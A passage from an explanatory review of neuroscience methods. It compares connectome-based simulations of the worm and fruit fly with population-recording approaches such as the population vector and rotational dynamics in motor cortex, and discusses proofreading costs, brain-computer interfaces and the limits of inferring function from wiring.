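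Newer models are less ambitious or use more data. *A data-driven biophysical network model* (2025) covers a core group of premotor neurons, which help decide whether the worm moves forward or backward, and feeds them signals from more than a hundred others. It takes the connections from the connectome and the cells' properties from recordings. The model switches between forward and backward states at seemingly random moments, much as real worms do. It suggests that gap junctions and chemical synapses play different roles in the switching, which could be tested in a worm. In *An integrative data-driven model simulating C. elegans brain, body and environment interactions* (2024), Zhao and colleagues connected a simulated nervous system to a simulated body and environment.

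Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that such models now reproduce specific behaviours but are still severely short of data. They distinguish a simulation, which only has to match an animal's outputs, from an emulation, which has to produce those outputs through the same internal causes.

Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) showed in *The digital sphinx* how far apart the two can be. They connected a simulation of the worm's 302 neurons to a simulated fruit fly, an animal whose legs alone have more motor neurons than the worm has neurons. Random connections carried signals from 148 sensors on the fly's body to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, and an artificial network converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's six legs. The team trained this network, but not the worm's connections, by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) until the legs copied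 recordings of real flies.

The fly walked with realistic joint angles and leg coordination. Brunton and colleagues call the model scientifically meaningless because worms have no legs. They argue that all the learning took place in the trained network, and that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's neurons. They were responding to Eon Systems, a company that had announced the "uploading" of a fly's brain without publishing a paper, but their warning applies to any model judged only by how its body moves.

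The journal's editors described the evidence for this basic claim as solid, but the reviewers had reservations. The most serious is that Brunton's team said a random network would do just as well but never ran the obvious control of swapping one in or shuffling the worm's connections. Creamer's preprint is persuasive about wiring largely because it includes a test of this kind. Two reviewers also pointed out that walking is rhythmic and that the worm's nervous system produces rhythms, so the wiring may have contributed to the result. One suspected that visual navigation would have been harder to get from a worm's connectome.

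The same reviewer raised a question that matters more for the field. Brunton's team knew in advance that their model was absurd, but if they had used a fly's brain with a fly's body, could they have told from the results whether the model was meaningful? Good walking would not have shown this. They could have removed the same neuron from the model and a real fly, and checked whether both changed in the same way.

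### Recording and perturbing every neuron

In 2023 Haspel and 27 co-authors proposed to collect the data that the simulations lacked. For every neuron and muscle cell in the worm, they want to measure an input-output function, a rule that gives the cell's activity over time from the activity of the cells that influence it. These rules would cover neuropeptides and other wireless signals as well as synapses. The researchers would then combine the rules into one model and connect it to a simulated body. The model should respond to any stimulus or manipulation as a living worm would.

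To find these rules, Haspel and colleagues would use light to activate neurons, alone and in groups, while recording the others. The worm's 302 neurons form about 90,000 pairs. They estimate that one automated setup running continuously could test 50,000 worms a year, more than 400 times as many as Randi's team used. They think a year's work on several setups might produce more data than all mouse experiments combined.

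The plan depends on pooling results from thousands of animals, which makes sense only if a given neuron does much the same job in each. Haspel and colleagues acknowledge that the extent of variation between worms is still disputed. The atlas gives some reason to worry, because the strength, timing and even the sign of a response often varied between trials and between worms. With enough data, a model might explain this variation by the state each worm was in, such as hunger. If it can't, it may describe an average worm whose behavior doesn't match that of any real worm.

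"Data was the limiting factor all along", Haspel and colleagues write of OpenWorm. On this view, the worm's history is weak evidence about whether a bottom-up approach can work, because researchers have had the neurons' connections but not what each neuron does with its inputs. The objection is that people can defend any disappointing project by saying it needs more data. One of the sphinx paper's reviewers doubted that adding detail to biological models would necessarily bring deeper insight, and noted that biologists don't know in advance which quantities to measure or how finely. The worm is probably the cheapest place to settle this disagreement.

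Konrad Körding is the last author of the proposal, and he also co-wrote the paper on the 6502 chip that people often cite against wiring diagrams. He concludes from the worm that neuroscientists should take more measurements of the parts. In a later essay, *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, Boyden and Körding (2025) complain that the existing datasets on the worm's wiring, genes and activity come from different animals and are too small for a model of the whole worm. They would record and stimulate each living worm, then map the molecules and wiring of the same animal. To test the resulting model, they suggest deleting an ion channel in both the simulation and a real worm and comparing the results.

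## Studying populations of neurons without a wiring diagram, 1986 to 2026

Worm biologists had a wiring diagram decades before they had good recordings of neural activity. Researchers who study how monkeys move have had to rely on recordings alone, because nobody has mapped the connections among the neurons of a monkey's motor cortex, the strip of brain that helps to control movement. They insert electrodes, record whichever neurons they reach and look for patterns across them. Their results are a good test of the fourth premise of the cost argument, that population-level methods yield more understanding for the same effort.

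### The population vector

In 1986 Apostolos Georgopoulos and two colleagues reported on monkeys that reached from a central button to whichever of eight surrounding buttons lit up. They studied 282 neurons in the arm area of the motor cortex. No neuron was reserved for one direction. A typical cell fired fastest for its preferred direction and more slowly the further the reach pointed away from it. For 224 of the cells, a simple curve described the firing rate well:

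firing rate = b + k cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the reach and the cell's preferred direction, b is the firing rate around which the cell varies, and k is how far its rate varies from b. One cell's firing rate does not determine the direction of a reach, because reaches 60 degrees to either side of the preferred direction produce the same rate.

To decode a reach, Georgopoulos's team drew one arrow per cell. The arrow points in the cell's preferred direction, C, and its length, w, is the firing rate minus b. The sum of the arrows is the population vector:

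P = w₁C₁ + w₂C₂ + … + wₙCₙ

Suppose three cells prefer 0, 120 and 240 degrees on a flat table, and each has a b of 20 spikes per second and a k of 10. The monkey reaches at 60 degrees, which none of them prefers.

- The 0-degree cell fires at 25, so its arrow has length 5 and points to 0 degrees.
- The 120-degree cell also fires at 25, so its arrow has length 5 and points to 120 degrees.
- The 240-degree cell fires at 10, which is 10 below b. A negative length turns its arrow round, so it points to 60 degrees with length 10.

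The first two arrows add up to an arrow of length 5 at 60 degrees, and the third adds 10 more in the same direction, so the population vector correctly points to 60 degrees. If the first cell fired at 27 instead of 25, the answer would shift to about 54 degrees. Errors like this tend to cancel out with more cells. Georgopoulos's team missed the true direction by about 16 degrees on average with all 224 cells, and by about 30 degrees with 12 cells chosen at random. They had recorded the cells one at a time, so their population was a composite, much like the worm in the 1986 wiring diagram.

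How well the population vector works depends on the shape of the cells' tuning curves. *Population coding in mouse visual cortex* describes cells that mostly respond to movement in two opposite directions. The arrows for those two directions cancel, and the population vector did much worse than more complex decoders given the same cells.

A more basic problem is that a decoder can work well without revealing what the neurons are doing. Tsytsarev, Volnova and colleagues (2025), in *Vectorial principles of sensorimotor decoding*, list other quantities that correlate with firing in the motor cortex, including the arm's speed, acceleration, position and joint angles. Some researchers have argued that the neurons control muscles, and that their apparent preference for certain directions follows from the geometry and mechanics of the limb. The population vector could point in the correct direction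 whether the neurons encode direction or control muscles.

Biologists settled a question of this kind in the leech. A leech bends away from a touch on its side, and four pressure-sensitive cells in each body segment have cosine-shaped tuning curves like those of the monkey's neurons. According to Tsytsarev and colleagues, the spike counts of these four cells locate a touch to within about 11 degrees around the body, and the leech aims its bend to within about 29 degrees. When experimenters stimulated two of the cells together, the leech bent in the direction of the vector sum, which ruled out the possibility that the most active cell alone determines the direction. They also measured the connections from these cells to 17 interneurons, and the connection strengths followed the same cosine rule. The leech does seem to compute a population vector, but showing this required stimulating the cells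 and measuring their connections.

### Activity as a path

An array of electrodes can record dozens of neurons at once. Their firing rates at each moment make a point in a space with one axis per neuron, as in the plot of the toy circuit. As the animal moves, the point traces a path. When the neurons' firing rates rise and fall together, the path stays within a small part of the space, so a few well-chosen axes may capture most of the variation. Researchers usually choose these axes with principal component analysis, which places the first axis along the direction of greatest variation, the second along the direction of greatest remaining variation, and so on.

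In *A neural manifold view of the brain*, Perich and Narain use "neural manifold" to mean the collective states that a population can reach, given its connections and the animal's behaviour. By this definition, the wiring still shapes the activity, even though nobody has measured that wiring.

When neural activity is described as a path rather than a population vector, researchers can also ask what makes the point move. One answer is that the motor cortex is a dynamical system, meaning its present state largely determines its next one. The Simons Foundation (2020) dates this idea to at least 1992, but it was hard to test until neuroscientists could record enough neurons.

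In the best-known test, *Neural population dynamics during reaching* (2012), Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues analysed 469 single neurons from the motor and premotor cortex of four monkeys, and another 364 recordings from electrode arrays in two of the animals. The monkeys saw a target, waited for a cue and then reached for it, either directly or around a barrier. Each of the nine data sets covered 27 to 108 kinds of reach, with an average of 810 trials per neuron.

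The team reduced each data set to its six strongest patterns by principal component analysis. Within those six dimensions, they searched for the plane in which the path rotated most strongly. If x and y are the point's coordinates in that plane, a pure rotation obeys two rules:

- rate of change of x = −ωy
- rate of change of y = ωx

A high x pushes y up and a high y pushes x down, so the point circles the centre at a speed set by ω. A pendulum does the same if one plots its position against its velocity.

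The activity did rotate, for about 1 to 1.5 turns, although a reach is not a rhythmic movement. It rotated in the same direction for every kind of reach, even for reaches in opposite directions, and started from wherever it had settled while the monkey was preparing. Shuffled data, simulated neurons tuned to hand velocity, and recordings from the monkeys' muscles did not show this pattern. Churchland and colleagues could nevertheless reconstruct the activity of a shoulder muscle almost perfectly (with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99) by adding one fast and one slow rotation.

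They also tested whether neural activity unfolds faster during fast reaches. It should if neurons represent the speed of the hand, but not in a dynamical system with a fixed ω. Fast reaches produced larger rotations at about the same speed, consistent with a fixed ω.

On average, the best plane captured 28% of the variance in the data. Most data sets contained two or three such planes with different frequencies, which together captured 50% to 70%. That is a lot for such a simple description of hundreds of neurons. But these percentages are for firing rates averaged over many near-identical reaches, so the rotations would probably capture less of the variance during any single reach.

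### What produces the rotations

Churchland and colleagues said they did not know which circuitry creates the rotation. It might lie within the motor cortex, or in loops through the spinal cord and deeper parts of the brain. Other researchers have since doubted that we can learn much about a mechanism from the rotation.

A simple sequence can easily produce a loop. Suppose one neuron peaks early in every reach and another peaks a little later. On a plot of the second against the first, the point moves right, then up and back to the left, then down to where it started. *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings* (2019) used Churchland's own data and some simple simulations to argue that rotations appear whenever neurons peak in a consistent order, and questioned whether they mean anything more. *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental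 datasets and modelling* (2024) proposes a physical source for such an order, a wave of activity that sweeps across the cortex and reaches some neurons before others. It also shows that the method has spread widely, to visual, auditory and prefrontal cortex and to tasks such as estimating an interval of time.

*Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System* (2016) had already tested a version of this objection. Its simulated neurons were tuned to velocity but responded with different delays, and the delays alone were enough to produce rotations. The researchers then reassigned each neuron's responses among the different reaches while keeping the overall relationships between neurons. The simulated rotations stayed about as strong as before, but those in real motor cortex depended on the true pairing of responses and reaches. This is decent evidence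 that the real rotations are more than tuned cells responding in sequence.

Finding rotations in motor cortex activity does not show where they come from. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* (2021) describes artificial networks trained to steady a simulated arm using feedback from the limb. The networks' activity rotated even without connections among their units, because the feedback itself rotated. When monkeys resisted a push on the arm, activity rotated in both the motor cortex and the somatosensory cortex, which receives touch and position signals. Rotations are weak or absent when monkeys grasp an object instead of reaching.

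So the pattern is real, and *Neural population dynamics in human motor cortex during movements* (2015) found something similar in two people with the motor neuron disease ALS as they moved a cursor with a finger. But local connections, feedback from the arm and travelling waves could each produce it, so the same pattern of activity is compatible with many wiring diagrams. This is the reverse of the degeneracy in the lobster, where a known wiring diagram allowed many patterns of activity.

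### Two views of explanation

Some neuroscientists would reply that the wiring is irrelevant. In 2021 the philosopher David Barack and the neurologist John Krakauer contrasted the Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views and favored the Hopfieldian one. Researchers in representation engineering later borrowed this contrast.

They illustrate the Sherringtonian view with monkeys that judge which way a cloud of dots is moving. Cells in one visual area respond to motion and signal cells in another area, which add up the evidence until it reaches a threshold and the monkey moves its eyes. This view explains the decision by specific cells connected in a particular order. On the Hopfieldian view, a population of neurons has a space of possible states, and thinking is movement within such spaces or transformation from one to another. Single cells matter only because they contribute to the space.

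Barack and Krakauer accept that wiring produces the space, but they place it one step further back in the explanation. Similarly, the way someone threw a ball explains how fast it hit a window, but the ball's impact at that speed is usually enough to explain why the window broke.

Their favourite example comes from a memory task in which monkeys had to recognise or recall a pair of pictures. Researchers estimated the number of independent ways, or dimensions, in which activity in the prefrontal cortex could vary, and found that it was lower on trials where the monkey made a mistake. The difference depended on neurons that respond to combinations of conditions, such as a certain picture in a certain task. The number of dimensions is a property of the whole population, so a cell-by-cell account would miss it. The finding is still a correlation, because the researchers did not reduce the number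 of dimensions to test whether doing so caused errors.

Krakauer put the case for population spaces more simply in an interview with Rutt, *EP 339 John Krakauer on Why Neuroscience Needs Behavior*. Anyone can follow a diagram of the few neurons that make a patient's leg kick when a doctor taps the knee. Krakauer doubts that a comparable diagram could ever explain how someone understands the word "justice".

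One reply is that the two views answer different questions. A population space may explain what a brain area computes, while a circuit may explain how its cells do so. Barack and Krakauer accept part of this, since they think circuits suffice to explain sense organs and the spinal cord. The worm's touch reflex is the sort of behaviour they would explain in Sherringtonian terms. Both men took part in a workshop at the Cognitive Computational Neuroscience conference, *Reconciling the dichotomy between Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views on neural computations* (2023), which listed what the Hopfieldian view had yet to incorporate, including the different jobs of different cell types and the circuit mechanisms that produce the population spaces.

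Others want to derive one description from the other. *A unifying perspective on neural manifolds and circuits for cognition* (Langdon, Genkin and Engel, 2023) collects cases in which researchers have matched a low-dimensional activity pattern to the connections that produce it. The clearest cases are in systems such as the fruit fly's sense of direction, where the layout of the cells mirrors the shape of the activity. *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation* (2026) argues that the conflict may disappear once researchers trace signals over several connections, because purely local wiring can produce activity that looks distributed. It adds that wiring is useful in practice because connections limit which routes a signal could take for inputs that nobody has tried, while recordings show how a circuit responded to inputs that someone did try.

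### Brain-computer interfaces

Whatever they explain, population recordings have been useful for building brain-computer interfaces, which turn neural activity into commands for a machine. Andrew Schwartz, who had worked with Georgopoulos in 1986, built an early one for monkeys with Dawn Taylor and Stephen Tillery. According to a University of Washington summary of their paper, *Direct cortical control of 3D neuroprosthetic devices* (2002), a population vector from only about 18 cells guided movements to targets in a three-dimensional virtual space. The researchers compared decoding after the fact with decoding in real time, which lets the animal see the result and adjust.

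In 2024 Nicholas Card and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, reported on a man whose speech ALS had made almost unintelligible. Surgeons had placed 256 electrodes in the part of his motor cortex that controls speech. As he tried to talk, a trained network converted the recordings into likely speech sounds, and language models turned the sounds into words. On the first day, with half an hour of training data and a vocabulary of 50 words, the system got 99.6% of words right. It later got 97.5% right with a vocabulary of 125,000 words. He used it in conversation at about 32 words a minute, roughly a fifth of normal speed.

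The team didn't need a connectome, and none exists for that part of a human brain. Their success without one is the best evidence for the fourth premise, if "understanding" means prediction. Part of the accuracy comes from the language models, which use patterns in English word sequences rather than information about the brain. The decoder also doesn't explain how the man's cortex plans a sentence.

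The cost of this result is hard to compare with the worm's $5 million, because an implant requires surgery, specialised hardware and clinical staff, and the method builds on decades of research in monkeys. A cost per neuron also makes little sense, because one electrode may pick up several neurons or none, and nobody identifies the cells in a wiring diagram. Laboratories can share the worm's map, whereas an implant serves one patient.

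If each of Churchland's trials took about three seconds, 810 trials would take about 40 minutes per neuron, compared with some seven weeks of one person's labour per neuron for the worm's map. The comparison is rough, because it leaves out the months needed to train a monkey, and the 469 neurons were a tiny sample of the motor cortex. It still suggests why population methods spread so quickly. A laboratory can publish something useful from a sample of neurons, whereas a wiring diagram with most of the neurons missing is of little use for tracing a circuit.

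A summary of sampled activity may fit the conditions a researcher tried but fail in others. In the toy circuit with two light sensors, suppose the researcher only ever makes the left side brighter. Unit B stays at zero and C always equals A, so one dimension describes everything. That description fails completely the first time the right side is brighter. The Transmitter reports that machine-learning researchers have found the same fault in standard methods for reducing dimensions, which can summarise a model well on its training data and then mislead on data of another kind. Experiments that silence or stimulate neurons can also lead researchers to attribute a function to the wrong group of units. In the worst case, the number of interventions needed for a full account of a circuit may grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

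### Every method on one chip

Jonas and Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the 6502 chip because, unlike with a brain, they could check whether an analysis had found the right answer. They had the chip's wiring and the state of every transistor at every moment, and they treated three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as its behaviours.

| Method | What it found | What it missed |
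|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Groups that store values, invert signals or control registers, the chip's small internal memories | The chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups do not reveal how it carries out instructions |
| Removing each transistor in turn | 1,565 made no difference, 1,560 stopped all three games, and the other 385 stopped one or two | No transistor is devoted to a game; each does a simple job, such as part of an addition |
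| Comparing each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors with strong preferences | The examples have no direct role in setting the brightness |
| Measuring correlations between transistors | Weak links between most pairs | The weak links hide strong coordination across many transistors |
| Averaging activity within regions | Rhythms that resemble those of a brain | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
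| Predicting one region's activity from another's past | Some true influences, such as that of the registers on the accumulator, which holds results | The reverse influence, in one game; it also suggested a link between two independent parts of the decoder |
| Reducing all activity to six patterns | Patterns that follow the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | The cycle in which the chip fetches, decodes and carries out instructions |

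The last method is the closest to what Churchland's team did, and it used data from every transistor instead of a sample. The patterns it found were real signals inside the chip. But someone who knew only that the chip has a clock and alternates between reading and writing would be far from knowing how it runs a game. Writers who cite this study against wiring diagrams should therefore also count it against population methods.

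Krakauer told Rutt that the paper caused an uproar among neuroscientists. Jonas and Kording raised several obvious objections themselves. Brains are far more parallel than the chip, their parts vary much more, and evolution works very differently from a small design team. The experiments were also limited, because the simulator was so slow that the chip only started up the games, and no task isolated a single operation such as addition. The method that found six patterns could detect only linear relationships, but transistors, like neurons, respond nonlinearly.

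In *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, the neuroscientist and blogger vigji makes what is probably the most important objection to the chip study, based on how the chip was made. Engineers designed each layer of a computer to work independently of the others so that the same game can run on different hardware, which means there is no reason for a transistor's activity to match anything on the screen. Development and learning cannot rebuild one layer of a brain separately. They adjust everything gradually, and vigji suggests that this ties the activity of the parts more closely to the outside world. Neuroscientists have found cells that respond to one particular person, erased specific memories in animals and decoded where an animal is about to go, which is more than the chip study would suggest is possible.

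The chip also differs from a brain in where behaviour is stored. The instructions for Donkey Kong are in a memory cartridge, so even a perfect understanding of the processor would not explain the game. A brain has no separate cartridge, and much of what an animal has learned is stored in the strengths of its connections. The chip is therefore a poor guide to how much a wiring diagram could reveal about a brain. It is still a fair test of the methods, and Jonas and Kording recommend it as one, because a researcher can immediately recognise a false result, such as a transistor specific to Donkey Kong.

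## The fruit fly: a cheaper map and the models built on it

Sydney Brenner passed over the fruit fly as too complex to map. Since 2020, neuroscientists have mapped most or all of the adult fly's brain several times, and proofreading the largest of these maps took about as many person-years as the whole worm project. The fly is therefore a good test of whether the first two premises of the cost argument, that complete maps are expensive and that they explain little, still hold when software does most of the tracing.

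### Correcting a machine's tracing

White and Southgate found every outline in the worm by eye. In the fly projects, software draws the outlines and people correct its mistakes. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes one such method, the flood-filling network, an artificial network that starts from a single pixel inside a cell and finds the rest of that cell's pixels. In an older method that needs less computing, a network marks the boundaries between cells, and software then joins neighbouring fragments where it finds little sign of a boundary.

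Both methods can split one neuron into several pieces or merge parts of different cells. A proofreader looks at the neuron's shape in three dimensions, checks the original images where something seems wrong, and cuts or joins the pieces. Most of the savings come from having people deal only with errors instead of every cross-section of every fibre.

*Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) describes how this worked in FlyWire, an online community that produced the first map of a whole adult fly brain. Fly laboratories corrected the neurons they wanted to study, and paid teams at Princeton and Cambridge did most of the rest. Volunteers also helped, and FlyWire invited the top 100 players of Eyewire, an online game in which people trace neurons, to try the system. On average, the paid proofreaders each practised on more than 200 cells before they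 could edit the real map.

The professionals started with every piece in the central brain containing a cell nucleus. They then worked through the remaining pieces in order of synapse count, down to 100 synapses, and finally added smaller pieces with at least one strong connection. To check the result, expert proofreaders went over 826 randomly chosen neurons again without knowing which ones were part of the check. The neurons scored 99.2% on a measure that penalises both missing and wrongly attached volume.

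### What the maps cost

*A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain* (Scheffer, Xu and colleagues, 2020) presented the "hemibrain", a map of a large part of one female fly's central brain. It has around 25,000 neurons and 20 million synapses, although many neurons are cut off at the edge of the imaged block. *The connectome of an insect brain* (Winding, Pedigo and colleagues, 2023) mapped the much smaller brain of a larva, which has about 3,000 neurons and half a million synapses. FlyWire, published in 2024, has 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses.

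The largest map covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fly. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025), in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, reported that imaging alone took 13 months on seven electron microscopes. *Cell* published the final version, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026), on 3 September 2026.

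| Map | Neurons | Proofreading (person-years) | Proofreading per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hemibrain, 2020 | About 25,000 | Over 50 | About 4 hours |
| FlyWire, 2024 | 139,255 | 33 | About 28 minutes |
| Male brain and nerve cord, 2025–26 | 166,691 | 44 | About 32 minutes |

The last column is based on a working year of 2,000 hours, as is FlyWire's own estimate. Dorkenwald's team timed 29,135 proofreading tasks and found an average of 79 seconds per edit. At that rate, the map's 3,013,513 edits took 33.1 person-years. The team calls this a rough estimate because many contributors were proofreading and analysing neurons at the same time.

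At the $120,000 per person-year assumed earlier for the worm, proofreading cost about $4 million for FlyWire, or $29 per neuron, and about $5.3 million for the male map, or $32 per neuron. The worm's $16,500 per neuron covers the whole process, so the figures are not directly comparable. FlyWire used images that another team had already made and released, and the male map came out of a decade-long partnership that also developed the software. Zanichelli and colleagues put recent work on larval zebrafish at roughly $100 per neuron, which is probably a fairer comparison. On that basis, the price per neuron has fallen by a factor of about 165 since 1986.

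The total labor has hardly fallen. The core team on the worm spent about 45 person-years on 302 neurons, and proofreaders spent 44 on the male fly's 166,691. Biologists used the savings per neuron to map a nervous system with 550 times as many neurons. So the first premise of the cost argument is still true of the labor needed for a state-of-the-art map, but it is a poor guide to how much labor the next map of the same animal will take. For example, the hemibrain took more proofreading than the whole female brain did four years later, even though the two maps are about equally accurate.

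### What a complete map leaves out

The map of the male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord is less complete than the funding agency UK Research and Innovation suggested in *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*, which announced that scientists had mapped every connection. Software detected the synapses, but a synapse is only useful for tracing a circuit if both sides belong to proofread neurons. Berg and colleagues report that this is true of 40.1% of the synapses in the male map. In FlyWire, the figure is about 42%.

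Most of the missing synapses are on twigs, the thin end branches where fly neurons receive most of their input. The software often leaves twigs unattached, and FlyWire's proofreaders concentrated on the thicker "backbones". They attached 93.7% of the sending sides of synapses but only 44.7% of the receiving sides. To raise the second figure to 50%, they would have had to check more than 700,000 more fragments. The FlyWire team expects further gains to come from better images and software rather than from more proofreading.

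A map that misses more than half the synapses can still show most of the important connections, because fly neurons often connect through many synapses. If each synapse has a 42% chance of appearing in the map, a connection with one synapse is missing 58% of the time, but one with ten is missing entirely less than 1% of the time. This estimate is a little optimistic, since a single lost twig can carry several of the ten synapses. But Dorkenwald and colleagues also conclude that the map includes nearly all connections with more than nine synapses. In their analyses, they count two neurons as connected only if they share at least five synapses.

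The adult maps also lack electrical synapses, which the microscopes could not reliably show at the resolution used. Unlike the worm's 1986 map, though, they include a prediction of which transmitter each neuron releases. A program makes these predictions from the images, and it was right for 94% of neurons whose transmitter biologists already knew. Researchers then usually treat acetylcholine as excitatory, and GABA and glutamate as inhibitory. If the program is equally accurate across the whole brain, about 8,000 of FlyWire's neurons have the wrong transmitter. Some of those errors would not affect a model, because a GABA neuron mislabeled as glutamate would still be treated as inhibitory.

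### What biologists learned from the maps alone

The hemibrain quickly became a useful reference. Finding out which neurons connect to a particular cell used to require genetic labelling or hand tracing, and often took months. Scheffer and colleagues point out that fly researchers can now look up the answer in seconds.

Some questions are about the wiring itself, and a map can answer those without recordings. Berg's team compared the male map with the female maps and found 7,205 neuron types that look the same in both sexes, 114 that differ in shape, 262 that only the male has and 69 that only the female has. The differences cluster in higher brain areas, while the sensory and motor neurons are mostly alike. According to *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, an announcement from MRC LMB, the Cambridge laboratory that also produced the worm map, 12% of neurons in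 the male brain differ in wiring. Male and female flies behave very differently in courtship and aggression, so these neurons are good places to look for the cause. Biologists still have to activate or silence these neurons to learn what they do.

FlyWire's analysis of the ocelli comes closer to explaining behaviour. The ocelli are three small eyes on top of the fly's head that detect blurred changes in brightness. Dorkenwald's team followed the pathway from the two side ocelli to neurons that carry commands out of the brain. Many neurons on this pathway receive inhibition from the ocellus on their own side and excitation from the opposite one, in closely matched amounts. A neuron on the left would so respond to brightness on the right minus brightness on the left, which is what unit B in the toy circuit computes. The team therefore proposed that the fly rolls its head and body until its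 ocelli face the light.

This short description of a computation came almost entirely from the map, but it also depends on the predicted transmitters. If both inputs were excitatory, the same neurons would add the two brightness levels instead of comparing them. Biologists already suspected that the ocelli help flies stay level, so they knew what kind of computation to look for. The circuit remains a hypothesis until someone tests it in a living fly.

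### A whole-brain model with almost nothing fitted

A more ambitious use of the map is to simulate the brain. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) built a model of the entire adult brain from FlyWire's connections and the predicted neurotransmitters.

Every neuron in the model follows the same rule. A spike from another neuron pushes its voltage up or down by an amount proportional to the number of synapses between the two cells. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires. Otherwise, the voltage leaks back towards its resting level. Suppose each synapse adds 0.25 millivolts and the threshold is 7 millivolts above rest. One spike through a 30-synapse connection is enough to fire the receiving neuron. A 10-synapse connection adds only 2.5 millivolts per spike, so at least three spikes must arrive close together.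 The team used standard values for the cells' electrical properties and left one free parameter, the effect of a single synapse.

They then switched on the simulated neurons that sense sugar or water and noted which others began to fire. The model correctly identified neurons that respond to these tastes in real flies and that flies need to start feeding. The team also activated simulated neurons in the brain's feeding area one at a time to predict which would drive motor neurons, then tested the predictions by activating neurons with light in living flies. The model was good at predicting how different tastes interact. When they stimulated touch-sensitive neurons of the antennae, it identified a small set of cells that biologists already knew to control antennal grooming. Most of the predictions they compared with experiments held up.

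By contrast, the worm model that Randi's team built from synapse counts failed badly, but the test was much more demanding. Randi's team wanted to predict the size of the response in every measured pair of neurons across the worm's head, whereas Shiu's team mostly asked which neurons would respond at all when a strong signal entered a pathway from the senses to the muscles. A model with crude connection strengths can correctly predict which neurons respond and still get the sizes of the responses wrong.

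Dorkenwald and colleagues list several reasons to expect failures elsewhere. An inhibitory synapse in a fly can conduct ten times as strongly as an excitatory one, so synapse counts may be a badly misleading measure of the balance between them. Some inhibition divides a cell's response instead of subtracting from it. The model also treats each neuron as a single point, although some large neurons have compartments that work partly independently. Zanichelli and colleagues, including Shiu, write that whole-brain fly models reproduce known circuit dynamics, but they also describe inferring function directly from structure as an unsolved challenge.

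### Training the unknown quantities

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Janne Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) searched for values of the unmeasured properties that would let the circuit do its job, instead of assuming those values. They chose the part of the visual system that detects motion because biologists have long known its function.

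The model, now called flyvis, has 45,669 neurons of 65 types, arranged on a hexagonal grid like the facets of the fly's eye. The connectome sets which types connect, at what spatial offset and through how many synapses. That leaves only 734 unknown numbers, because all neurons of a type share the same values. These numbers include how quickly each type of cell responds and how strong one synapse is between a given pair of types. The team trained them, together with a decoder that read out the result, to estimate how each part of the picture was moving in scenes from an animated film. They repeated the training to get 50 versions of the model.

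The researchers trained the model without any recordings of neurons, so they could compare it with recordings afterwards. Its predictions agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. This is probably the best evidence that researchers can predict neural activity from a wiring diagram without recordings, if they also know what the circuit does. They know this much less well for most of the brain.

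The 50 versions do not all work in the same way, however. In *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, Liu (2026) describes two groups of them that differ in a cell type called T4c, which responds best to motion in one direction in one group and in the opposite direction in the other. The groups' average errors on the training task are 5.297 and 5.316, a difference of less than half a percent, so no one could tell from the task scores alone which group resembles a fly.

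Aashish Dhawan's *FlyHack* (2026) found that this affects explanations as well as predictions. It tested claims about how flyvis works, and the conclusions depended on which trained version a researcher examined and how she intervened in it. She might silence a cell type in one version, see the motion signal disappear and conclude that the cell type is essential, when another version with the same wiring would have led her to a different conclusion. Repeating the experiment across many versions would reveal the disagreement, but to find out which version matches the fly, she would need to record from or manipulate a real one.

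### How few recordings can settle the matter

These disagreements are an example of degeneracy, which Marder's laboratory had found in the lobster. In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (2025), Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar worked out when degeneracy can be removed.

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar used pairs of artificial networks, with a "teacher" representing the real brain and a "student" representing a researcher's model of it. The student has exactly the teacher's connection weights, as if from a perfect connectome, but not the properties of its neurons, such as how strongly each one responds to its input. They trained these properties in the student and found that the shared weights often do little to constrain its activity.

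A chain of two neurons shows why. A signal of 3 enters neuron X, which multiplies it by an unknown gain *a* and passes the result to neuron Y through a connection of known strength 1. Y multiplies what it receives by an unknown gain *b*:

output = 3 × a × b

If the output is 6, then *a* times *b* must be 2. X could have a gain of 1 and Y a gain of 2, or the other way round. The wiring and the output are the same in both cases, but X's activity is 3 in the first case and 6 in the second. If the researcher records X and finds that its activity is 6, then *a* is 2 and *b* must be 1, which gives Y's gain without recording from Y.

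In the larger networks, too, recordings from a small subset of neurons were enough to make the student's activity match the teacher's, including in unrecorded neurons. The number of recorded neurons needed depends mainly on how many independent patterns the activity contains, and much less on how many neurons there are. This makes sense because the connectome supplies the weights, of which a network of 1,000 neurons can have up to a million. If each neuron has one unknown gain and one unknown threshold, the recordings only have to determine those 2,000 values.

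Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's result also helps explain why Creamer's model of the worm did so well once it had recordings to fit. But the theory assumes that the student has the right weights and the right kind of neuron. A real connectome has synapse counts instead of weights and lacks the wireless signals. A biologist would probably need more recordings than the theory suggests, and no number of recordings would fully make up for a model that leaves out something important.

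### Real wiring against shuffled wiring

The control missing from Brunton's sphinx was to shuffle the connections and check that the model gets worse. Liu's paper from November 2026 shows that this test can also mislead, because the researcher has to choose values for everything that the connectome leaves out. Liu distinguishes three ways to make the comparison:

- **Shared settings.** The researcher finds settings at which the model with the real wiring works, and then uses the same settings for the shuffled wiring.
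- **Separate tuning.** She looks for the best settings for each wiring independently, and compares the two best cases.
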